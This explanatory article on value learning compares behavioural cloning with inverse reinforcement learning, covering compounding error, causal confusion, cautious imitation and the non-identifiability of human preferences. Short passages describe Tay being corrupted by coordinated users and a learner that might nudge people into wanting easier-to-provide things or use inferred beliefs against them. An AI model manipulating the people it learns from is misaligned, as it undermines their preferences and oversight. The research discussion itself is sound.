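# Copying human conduct versus modelling the reasons behind it in value learning

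## Two ways to learn values from people

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research that studies how a machine can learn from people what to do and what to aim for, without a programmer writing all of it down. Broadly, the machine can either copy what people do, or work out why they do it and act on those reasons.

Suppose a new office assistant is learning the job by watching an experienced colleague. She skips the Tuesday planning meeting because she owes a client a report by noon and nothing on the agenda concerns her. The next Tuesday, no reports are due and the agenda includes a project the assistant works on. If he copies her conduct, he has learned that people in this job skip the Tuesday meeting, so he skips it. If he looks for her reasons, he has learned something closer to "client deadlines come before meetings that don't concern you", so he goes. On Thursday, a client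 deadline clashes with a different meeting, which doesn't concern him but which he has never seen her miss. He attends if he is copying her, and stays at his desk if he is following her reasons.

Suppose two new employees see a colleague skip a Tuesday meeting when a deadline is near. One copies the absence, and the other tries to infer the reason for it. Under the same deadline, both would skip the meeting, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. They would act differently only when circumstances changed, and even then the one who inferred a reason would do better only if the guess was right. The colleague may have skipped because of the deadline, or because of a dislike for the person who chairs the meeting, and a single absence is consistent with these and many other explanations.

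### Learning by copying

A demonstration is a recorded example of behaviour that a system learns from, such as a drive, a game or a written reply. In its usual technical form, it pairs each situation the expert met with the action the expert took. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), uses this form. A policy is a rule or trained model that maps a situation to an action. "If it's Tuesday, skip the meeting" is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns camera images into steering angles. Imitation learning means training a policy from demonstrations.

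The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised training to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. The Stanford lecture notes *Imitation Learning* define it as choosing, from the available policies π, the one that minimises the sum of L(π(x), πₑ(x)) over the situations x in the demonstrations. Here πₑ(x) is what the expert did in situation x, and L is a penalty that grows as the two actions differ. No term in the sum represents what the expert wanted. *Learning from imitation*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, likewise says the aim is to match the demonstrator's behaviour as closely as possible, whatever the demonstrator's goals might be.

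The sum also covers only the situations the expert visited. The lecture notes give the example of someone learning to cross a city quickly by watching an expert driver. A clone memorises which way to turn at each intersection it saw the expert cross, so it has no guidance at an intersection the expert never reached. Such an intersection is off-distribution, meaning it differs from the situations in the training data. A learner's own mistakes can also take it off-distribution. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp leaves it facing a scene that no demonstration contained.

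Still, a cloned policy is more than a lookup table. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that a trained policy learns patterns in how the expert acts, so it can often handle new situations that share a structure with the old ones. The difficulty is deciding which similarities matter. For example, the fact that two days are both Tuesdays is the wrong similarity to rely on.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn much of their conduct by the same method. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers further train a model to reproduce chosen example outputs, which are demonstrations in the sense above. For instance, they can fine-tune a model on a collection of refusals to make it decline dangerous requests, which *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classes as safety SFT. Many current models also learn,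 partly from examples, to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax fine-tunes on records in which thinking alternates with actions and with what the model observes after each action.

### Three meanings of "modelling the reasons"

Researchers use phrases like "learning why" for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them tells us little about the others.

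**Inferring a hidden goal and acting for it.** A reward function expresses an agent's goal numerically. For a driver crossing a city, it might subtract a point for every minute on the road. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a shift from asking how an expert solves a task to asking why the expert acts that way. The system can then use the reward function to plan for itself, including along streets the driver never used. An assistance game is a two-player model in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at first. The assistant infers the goal while helping the person achieve it.

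This ability to extend to new situations depends on an assumption about people. In the Future of Life Institute's 2018 podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, the computer scientist Hadfield-Menell described IRL as a way of modelling behaviour that assumes the person is pursuing a goal. Every learning method needs some such bias to get beyond its data, and this one works well to the extent that people behave like goal-seekers. Goal inference is also closer to copying in practice than the names suggest. In *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2021), Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar observe that most work of this kind treats the demonstrator as ideal or nearly so, and uses the inferred reward mainly as an intermediate mathematical step towards mimicking the demonstrator. They aim instead to understand imperfect behaviour, including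 the biased beliefs behind it.

**Attributing mental states.** Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them in prediction. What people do depends on their beliefs as well as their goals. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) gives the example of a diner who starts in a room where she can see that the Chinese restaurant is open. She walks on until she can see the Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, turns back and eats Chinese food. An observer who notes only where she ate will conclude that she likes Chinese food best, while one who tracks what she could see, and when, will conclude that she wanted Japanese. If the Japanese restaurant had been open, the same walk would suggest weak or inconsistent preferences.

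Goal inference and theory of mind overlap. Gelpí and colleagues note that one can treat theory of mind as a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the observer infers a reward from actions that make sense given the agent's beliefs. The two are still worth distinguishing because a system may correctly infer what a person believes and wants, then do nothing to help them or use the knowledge against them, as swindlers do.

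Attributing mental states also differs from predicting behaviour well. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) discuss a model trained on records of where people walk. It may learn that pedestrians with a certain history tend to end up at a certain café, but it cannot predict where they would go if they came to believe the café was closed, because it does not represent that belief. Doering and colleagues therefore build a system with separate components for beliefs and desires, so that an experimenter can change one and see how this affects the predicted destination. They acknowledge that any finite stretch of behaviour is compatible with many combinations of belief and desire, and that outside a simulation nobody has the true ones to check against.

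**Training on stated rationales.** A rationale is a stated reason for an action, whether or not that reason produced the action. Rationale-supervised training uses explanations of conduct, either alongside the conduct or in place of it. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) describes an unusually explicit version. Each step of a demonstration contains what the demonstrator saw and did, along with a thought in plain words. In the video game Minecraft, for example, a player walking towards a tree might remark that she needs wood for a shelter before dark. Training penalises the system separately for thoughts and actions that differ from the recorded ones.

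Hu and Clune rightly call this imitation learning, because the system imitates explanations as well as acts. It doesn't have to uncover anything hidden, since the demonstrator has already put the reason into words. Suppose the colleague in the office says, as she picks up her laptop, "I've got a client deadline." The assistant may learn a principle about deadlines, or he may equally learn that this is what people say when they skip a meeting. Researchers call reasoning faithful when the action depends on the stated reasoning, so that changing the reasoning changes the action. Training on rationales does not by itself guarantee this.

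Another worry is that the reasons people give may not be the ones that led them to act. In procedure cloning, a relative of behavioural cloning that CeSIA describes, the system copies the intermediate steps of an expert's search, including dead ends. Those steps did lead to the expert's choice, but there is no such guarantee for human explanations. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, draw on behavioural research to argue that people seldom do what they consciously believe to be wrong. Instead, they redescribe what they did until it looks acceptable, most often after the fact. A machine that learns from their explanations may learn to do the same.

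The word "reasoning" can be ambiguous. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which reports the AI company Anthropic's comparison of training on demonstrations with training on explanations, uses it to mean the explanation the model gives the user, and explicitly not the model's internal trace. A rationale and a chain of thought can therefore be separate texts, and a result about one may not apply to the other.

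### Reasons that move people and reasons that justify what they do

This leaves open whether the reasons are good. Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, the consideration someone acts on, from a normative or justifying reason, a consideration that counts in favour of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but the minister is corrupt and introduces it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

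Learning someone's reasons helps only if those reasons deserve to be followed. Suppose a minister introduces a sound tax in order to enrich her family. A learner that copies her decision also introduces a sound tax. A learner that correctly infers her motive and adopts it will, at the next decision, choose whatever policy enriches her family, so the more accurate inference leads to worse conduct.

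Kim, Donaldson and Hooker illustrate the point with a shoplifter, who takes a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. A learner could recover both reasons perfectly. On the principle that Kim, Donaldson and Hooker defend, those reasons don't justify the theft, because the thief cannot consistently suppose that everyone with the same reasons does the same. If they did, shops would lock up their watches and nobody would get away with it. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, a later paper by the same three philosophers (2019), traces the confusion to the word "values", which can mean what people care about or what they ought to do. Observation can establish what people care about, but the paper argues that neither observation nor IRL can establish what anyone ought to do, since that would derive an "ought" from an "is".

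Kim and colleagues reject the missing premise, that machines ought to reflect the values we observe in people, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. Selecting good examples doesn't rescue the premise, since whoever selects them has already decided what counts as good behaviour. The researchers discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching considerate pedestrians, and they suggest that the same machine, trained among jostling pedestrians in New York, would become a "demon wheelchair".

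This seems correct as an argument about justification, and it applies to both copying and goal inference. A learner trained on decent examples may still behave very well, but nothing in its training shows that its aims are the right ones. Stated rationales differ slightly because a teacher can write down why an act is right, not merely what moved somebody to do it. The training data can therefore contain justifying reasons, but this doesn't guarantee that the learner will act on them.

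### Unfamiliar situations and manipulation

For a system in use, the two most important questions about any of these methods are whether the system still behaves well in situations unlike its training data and how hard it is to manipulate.

The office example shows how learning reasons can help in unfamiliar situations. A rule about deadlines and irrelevant agendas applies on any day of the week, while a rule about Tuesdays does not. But a wrong reason also carries over to new situations. A clone in an unfamiliar situation may do something arbitrary, whereas a system that has inferred the wrong goal may pursue it competently where no one thought to check.

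Manipulation here means getting a learner to adopt or act on values that its legitimate teachers do not hold. One way to do this is to give the learner corrupt examples. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users' messages to it. When some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it answered in the same style until Microsoft shut it down. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell recalled that users of the forum 4chan had noticed how suggestible Tay was and organised to exploit it. Learners that infer goals are also vulnerable to corrupt examples, because they too start from behaviour.

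In misled inference, the manipulator behaves so that the learner draws a false conclusion about what somebody wants or believes. For example, a co-worker who wants the assistant out of the Tuesday meeting could make a show of leaving the meeting with a stack of client files. Systems that infer mental states from actions typically assume that people take fairly sensible routes to their goals. Doering and colleagues state this assumption openly and acknowledge that strongly irrational or adversarial movement would break the link between people's intentions and their actions.

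A system that acts on reasons can also be misled by bad arguments, because it has to be open to new reasons and some of the people offering them will be lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Shakespeare's Othello, who kills the innocent Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she was unfaithful. Iago doesn't need to show Othello other husbands committing murder, because the false premise and Othello's own ideas about honour are enough to lead him to kill her. Arguments would not affect a system that only copied actions.

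Manipulation can also mean the learner influencing the people it learns from. A system that takes its aims from what people choose or approve of has some power over those choices and approvals. It could satisfy people by doing what they want or by nudging them to want things that are easier to provide, and an accurate model of their minds would help it do either.

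## Driving by copying, and learning the wrong cue

Driving has been a test of behavioural cloning since the late 1980s, when the computer scientist Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a vehicle. The method suits driving because most adults can demonstrate the skill, though hardly anyone could fully describe how to drive well. But driving has also exposed two weaknesses in cloning. Small errors can carry a car into situations the human driver never met, and a clone can predict the driver's actions almost perfectly while responding to the wrong cue.

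### How small errors compound

Behavioural cloning penalises departures from the expert's actions only in situations the expert met. Let ε be the share of those situations in which the clone acts differently from the expert. Once the clone is driving, its error rate in the situations it meets itself is the one that matters. That rate can be very different from ε, because each action affects what the driver sees next.

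If the clone steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the car closer to the kerb than the human driver ever let it get. The demonstrations contain few images like this, so the clone's next action is less reliable, and another error takes the car further from anything in the data. A skilled driver may never have left the middle of the lane, and so may never have demonstrated how to get back to it.

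*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound of εT² on a clone's average number of mistakes per drive, where ε is its error rate in the expert's situations and T is the number of steps in the drive. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples this bound, and some problems do reach it. For example, a clone with an error rate of 0.1% (ε = 0.001) averages εT = 0.1 errors per 100-step drive on the expert's own drives. In the worst case, all of those errors fall on the first step, so one drive in ten goes wrong at once and never recovers. Each of those drives contains 100 mistakes, so the average across all drives is 10.

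Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's advice on situations the learner gets into. First the expert drives, and the learner trains on the record. Then the learner drives, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached. The learner retrains on the old and new examples, and the cycle repeats. The bound becomes roughly uεT, where ε is now the error rate in the situations met during these practice drives, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If mistakes are easy to correct, u is about 1, and the same numbers give 0.1 mistakes per drive. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, as when a car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10.

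Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart can fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering, and each round of training added a lap, or about 1,000 examples. A plain clone got no better with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the plain clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached them, so the clone had no example of getting free.

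More than a decade later, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can often escape the quadratic bound. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which sums log(1/π(a|s)) over the demonstrations and so penalises a clone for giving a low probability to the action a that the expert took. Language models already train on this loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

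8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of demonstrated runs. If each step can earn up to one point, R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The proof uses the fact that a clone and a consistent expert face the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at any point during a run is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, so the expert's runs are enough to estimate it.

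The improvement requires that the expert always act the same way in the same situation, that the clone use the same parameters at every step, and that the candidate policies include the expert's. Human drivers don't always act the same way in the same situation, and nobody knows whether a given network can represent a human driver's policy. For experts whose actions vary, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the run's length, even if the learner can query the expert. In their experiments, the expert was a neural network and the clone had the same design. The clone's performance held steady as runs got longer in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, but fell in a bracket-matching task where longer runs required a more complex expert.

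When actions take continuous values, as steering and braking do, a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a physically stable system, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). The paper also gives early evidence that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of situations prevent this.

### The brake light

The bounds above count errors but don't explain their causes. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) argued that errors often occur because the learner mistakes what the expert was responding to.

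"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network that can see it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, this network fails to brake when it should, because it waits for a light that comes on only when it brakes. The network without the dashboard has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

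The extra input does harm because it gives the clone an easier way to score well in training. The usual test on recordings held back from training doesn't reveal the problem. A human is driving in those recordings too, so the light still predicts the braking.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced this effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained otherwise identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave some of them an extra input showing the expert's previous action. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did as well. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in held-back recordings better than the others did, but played worse.

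They also pointed to an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which Dequan Wang and colleagues trained clones on overhead images, with or without a record of the car's past positions. Lower perplexity means that a clone predicts the expert's actions better.

| Input to the clone | Perplexity on held-back driving | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
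| Images and past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Images only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The spread in collisions is wide, but the clone with more information did worse on every measure of actual driving. Wang and colleagues did not set out to test for causal confusion, so their result is consistent with it but does not establish it as the cause.

More recordings of the same kind may not help. In one of the control tasks, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the planted cue carried 0.654. Once they accounted for the previous situation and action, all three fell below 0.03 bits, so a standard statistical test would have identified none of them as a cause. To tell the real causes from the planted cue, someone has to change something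 and see what happens.

De Haan and colleagues' fix first trains one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each is a hypothesis about what the expert responds to. The system can then ask the expert what to do in the situations where these hypotheses disagree most, or it can try different hypotheses and keep the one that earns the most reward. Trying hypotheses identified the true causes in both control tasks within tens of attempts and improved play in all three Atari games. Asking the expert failed on Atari but worked in the control tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands in one of them. De Haan and colleagues tested the fix only where they had planted the misleading cue themselves. Trying hypotheses also requires a reward signal, so the system no longer learns from demonstrations alone.

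This repair identifies which cues the expert responds to. It doesn't infer a goal, attribute mental states or train on stated rationales, so the resulting system still copies the expert, but it uses the right cues.

The later paper *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes Pong clones that relied on the score on the screen. Its method, which needs neither an expert nor any practice, hides whole objects at random during training so the clone cannot depend on any one of them. Across 27 Atari games with a planted cue, the method raised the mean score from 73.2% to 105.6%, on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%. The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so large gains in some games account for much of the improvement in the mean.

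### Repeating the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, traced many cases of causal confusion to one cue, the expert's own previous action. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. With 0 for braking and 1 for accelerating, the record might read 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every step correctly except the one where the driver sets off. If it drove the car, it would stay at the light forever. Any clone that sees two successive camera frames can infer the last action and learn to repeat it, which Wen and colleagues call the copycat problem.

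They looked for it in six simulated robots, using clones that could see the robot's joint positions at the current and previous moments. For each robot, they trained a separate network to predict the next action from the preceding nine, and the clone's actions were always easier to predict than the expert's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the network's average squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn less reward. Some simulated cheetahs never moved from their starting position.

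Removing the history isn't a good solution, because a single snapshot of joint positions doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. In five of the six tasks, clones with the history did somewhat better than clones without it. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the clone's internal representation, and trained the clone to prevent this. The second network also received the current action, so training didn't push the clone to discard information that the two actions share. A further penalty limited how much information the clone passed on internally.

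The full method needs only the original demonstrations. It raised the average reward on a two-legged walking task from 592 to 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428. On a humanoid robot, it raised the average only from 565 to 671, compared with the expert's 4,963. Clones that worked from images, as driving systems do, showed no significant improvement.

### Imitation in robots and cars now

Imitation is still a dominant way to train self-driving vehicles and robots, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). The paper studies two remedies for compounding error. The first is action chunking, in which the policy commits to a short sequence of actions at a time. The second is exploratory data collection, in which demonstrations are collected to cover a wider range of situations than the expert would normally visit.

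Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Some driving models also train on written reasons. Large-scale training hasn't solved the problem of misleading cues. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes visual robustness as unresolved in these models and cites evidence that visual content irrelevant to the task can affect what they do. *PerturBot* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to train models not to rely on such cues.

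A car can also end up off-distribution through no action of its own, for example when it gets a new sensor or the weather changes. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider a driver who brakes according to how well the tyres grip the road. The recordings contain the car's speed and its distance from obstacles, but only a noisy indication of grip, such as wheel slip. A clone that uses the noisy reading goes wrong when the sensor changes, while one that ignores it goes wrong when the relationship between grip and speed changes.

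Their method, CausIL, instead estimates which action the driver would take most often at a given speed and distance if someone set the car to those values and left the grip to vary as it normally does. Bo and Ghassami prove that recordings alone are enough to work this out under certain assumptions, including that the noisy reading and the car's previous state each carry enough information about grip. The policy carries over to new conditions only if the driver's way of responding and the overall mix of good and poor grip stay the same.

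In simulations with 100 to 1,000 training examples, CausIL stayed accurate under both kinds of change, while each change made at least one of the two clones less accurate. CausIL also did better in a test on real measurements from intensive care patients, although a programmed rule stood in for the clinicians' decisions. The method gives up some flexibility for this robustness. It chooses a single action for each speed and distance, so it cannot brake earlier on an icy day, as the driver would.

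### Why copying can be the cautious choice

Despite these failures, copying has a safety advantage. Suppose a system watches a taxi driver and infers that the goal is to reach the destination quickly, missing that the driver also cares about the passengers' comfort. A planner pursuing this goal will corner as hard as the car can manage and may find manoeuvres that no taxi driver has ever tried. The better it plans, the further it may depart from what the driver wanted. A clone trained on the same drives has no misread goal to optimise. It takes corners at about the speed the driver did, which keeps the passengers comfortable even though nothing in the clone represents comfort.

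This argument works only if the clone stays close to what people have shown it, and both compounding error and causal confusion can prevent that. A clone that fails to brake for a pedestrian because the brake light is off is dangerous even though it has no goal. It would help if an imitator could detect when its prediction of what the demonstrator would do was uncertain.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks the demonstrator to take over when it is uncertain. The imitator starts with many candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that rises or falls with how well the model predicts the demonstrator's actions. At every step, it ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each possible action, it then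 takes the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns.

Suppose two models remain. One gives braking a probability of 0.9 and continuing 0.1, while the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it brakes with probability 0.6, continues with probability 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining 0.3. If both models gave the same probabilities, it would never ask.

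Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

Most earlier theory assumed that the learner could start again after each attempt, as if a driver received a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. They prove that the probability of asking for help shrinks towards zero over time, and that the imitator's choices converge on the demonstrator's as long as the true model stays among those it considers. The chance that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most α/w, where w is that model's initial weight.

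Their main safety theorem concerns events that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout. If such an event would have had probability p, the theorem gives an upper limit on its probability under the imitator while the true model remains in consideration. The limit goes to zero as p does. Nobody has to specify in advance which events are bad or how bad they could be.

But the limit falls very slowly. Suppose there are two possible actions, the true model starts with half of the total weight, and α is a hundredth of that. Even for a single step, the limit drops below 100% only when p is less than about 10⁻⁴²⁸. The theorem therefore shows that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but it gives no useful figure for the risk of a crash. The travel agent example suggests that the imitator can do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

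The proofs also assume that one of the candidate models matches the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic for people. Setting α requires an estimate of w, and they give no general advice on how to get one. A smaller α makes the imitator less likely to discard the true model but leads to more requests for help. The safety theorem requires the world to respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The demonstrator must also always be available to answer, which is easier to arrange for restaurant bookings than for a moving car.

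## Inferring a person's goals from their choices

A model trained to imitate a taxi driver copies the driving without representing its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover that goal. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal for some unknown reward function. In its basic form, IRL doesn't attribute beliefs to the person or train on anything the person says, though some later versions do.

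### Why a goal might transfer when a policy doesn't

Suppose the driver always crosses the river by the old bridge, and one morning the city closes it. A policy of heading for the old bridge no longer works. A system that has inferred a reward function that subtracts a point for every minute on the road can take a current map and plan a route over another bridge. It may also find a faster road that the driver overlooked. Toussaint (2024) lists both benefits in the lecture slides *Inverse RL*: a reward function can lead to a different policy in a different setting, and the learner can outdo the demonstrator.

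Both depend on finding the right reward function, and Ng and Russell showed that many candidates fit the same behaviour. The simplest is zero everywhere, which makes every route equally good, so the one the driver took is optimal. They suggested preferring a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out zero, but the driver's real reward function may have a narrower margin.

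Other candidates are harder to dismiss. Give every place in the city an arbitrary score Φ, and change the reward for moving from place s to place s′ by action a as follows:

R₂(s,a,s′) = R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, the present value of a point earned at the next step. Over a long journey the added terms cancel, except for the score of the starting point, which the driver can't change. The same routes are therefore best under both R₁ and R₂. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that expert behaviour alone can determine a reward function only up to a choice of Φ.

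Some of this ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing else changes, but it can undermine the transfer that made IRL attractive. Suppose a café's lunch special is soup on half of all days and curry on the other half, and a customer always orders the special instead of a sandwich without knowing which it will be. Her orders show only what the special is worth to her on average. She may love soup and dislike curry, or the reverse. If the café stops making curry, the first reward function predicts that she will keep ordering the special, and the second that she will switch to sandwiches. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that none of the standard IRL models can guarantee transfer when the consequences of actions change, even if the model of the person is exactly right. Watching her on days when she knows what the special is would show which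 dish she prefers, so more varied observation helps resolve the ambiguity when people choose perfectly.

### Allowing for mistakes

People don't choose perfectly. The usual way to allow for this is to assume that a person is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, which means more likely to choose an option the better it is. The learner then applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) ∏ [ exp(βQ_R(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ_R(s,a′)) ]

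R is a candidate reward function, and P(R) is its prior probability, before the learner sees any choices. The product ∏ runs over the observed choices, each an action a that the person took in a situation s. Q_R(s,a) is the total reward that someone with reward function R can expect from taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on. The sum Σ runs over every available action a′. β is the person's assumed rationality. At β = 0 their choices are random, and when β is large they almost always take the best option. The symbol ∝ means that the learner rescales the results to add up to 1.

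Suppose someone who says they are dieting picks cake over salad. If their goal is health, salad is worth 1 point and cake 0, and if it is pleasure, the values are reversed. Because the person has mentioned a diet, the learner starts with a probability of 80% for health and 20% for pleasure. At β = 1, someone who wants health picks cake with probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 0.27, and someone who wants pleasure picks it with probability 0.73. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.8 × 0.27 ≈ 0.215 for health and 0.2 × 0.73 ≈ 0.146 for pleasure. The probability that the person wants health falls to 0.215/(0.215 + 0.146), or about 60%.

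| Assumed β | Chance of cake if the goal is health | Chance of cake if the goal is pleasure | Probability of health after the cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 3% |

The same slice of cake can leave the learner's opinion unchanged or nearly reverse it, depending on the value of β, which the slice does nothing to establish. Observing more slices doesn't help much. Five in a row at β = 1 also lower the probability that the person's goal is health to 3%, because the formula treats each lapse as an independent slip, and five independent slips would be very unlikely.

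But lapses from a diet are seldom independent. Suppose that whenever cake is in view, temptation adds 2 points to its apparent value. Someone who wants health then sees cake as worth 2 and salad as worth 1, so at β = 1 they pick cake with probability 0.73, the same probability as for a pleasure-seeker who feels no such temptation. A learner comparing these two hypotheses can't tell from the choices whether the person wants cake or has a weakness for it. Both hypotheses make the choices equally likely, so the probability that the person wants health stays at 80% however many choices the learner observes.

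### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this difficulty is completely general. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including the person's skill, bias and weakness. A planner and a reward function explain a person's behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. Any reward function can be part of such an explanation, because some planner ignores its input and always produces the observed behaviour.

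Armstrong and Mindermann make the learner's job as easy as possible by supposing that it already knows what the person would do in every situation. More observation therefore can't help. Four of the explanations that remain are these:

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour | Zero everywhere | Anything at all |
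| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person would do, 0 for anything else | Copy the person |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person would do, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the person would do |
| The person's true planner, altered to pursue the opposite of any reward it receives | The true reward function with its sign reversed | Work against the person |

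The second row is equivalent to behavioural cloning, so a system that settles on it ends up imitating the person despite having carried out goal inference. The third and fourth rows assume the person reliably does what they least want. In the cake example, this corresponds to a negative β. At β = −1, choosing cake raises the probability that the person wants health from 80% to 92%.

Scientists often face this kind of problem, because infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a planner and reward function explaining a person's behaviour needs only one more short instruction, to run the planner on the reward, to produce the behaviour itself. So no explanation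 can be much simpler than the behaviour. Conversely, a program for the behaviour needs only a line or two more to produce any of the first three explanations in the table, so these are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fourth is the true explanation with two minus signs added, so it is almost as simple as the true one.

They also argue that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the first three, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even someone who knew all of a person's behaviour would still have to make many judgements about which parts of it were mistakes, and these judgements vary between cultures and even from one occasion to the next.

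Armstrong and Mindermann call their claim about the true explanation's complexity a conjecture, and their support for it is mostly qualitative. One could object that the shortest program for human behaviour may well contain human goals as a working part, so the true explanation would be little more complex than the behaviour. The rest of the argument would still hold, because if no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour, the true one can at best tie with the first three for simplicity.

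The weaker premise concerns the choice of programming language, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a contrived language, the true explanation could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number are short, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. They also count two explanations as tied if their lengths differ by less than some small constant. Even a small difference can matter, because a common way to favour simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of program, so a ten-bit difference would favour one explanation about a thousandfold. But which sign is favoured could depend on whether the language has a shorter command for "maximise" or "minimise", which would be an odd way to decide what a person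 wants.

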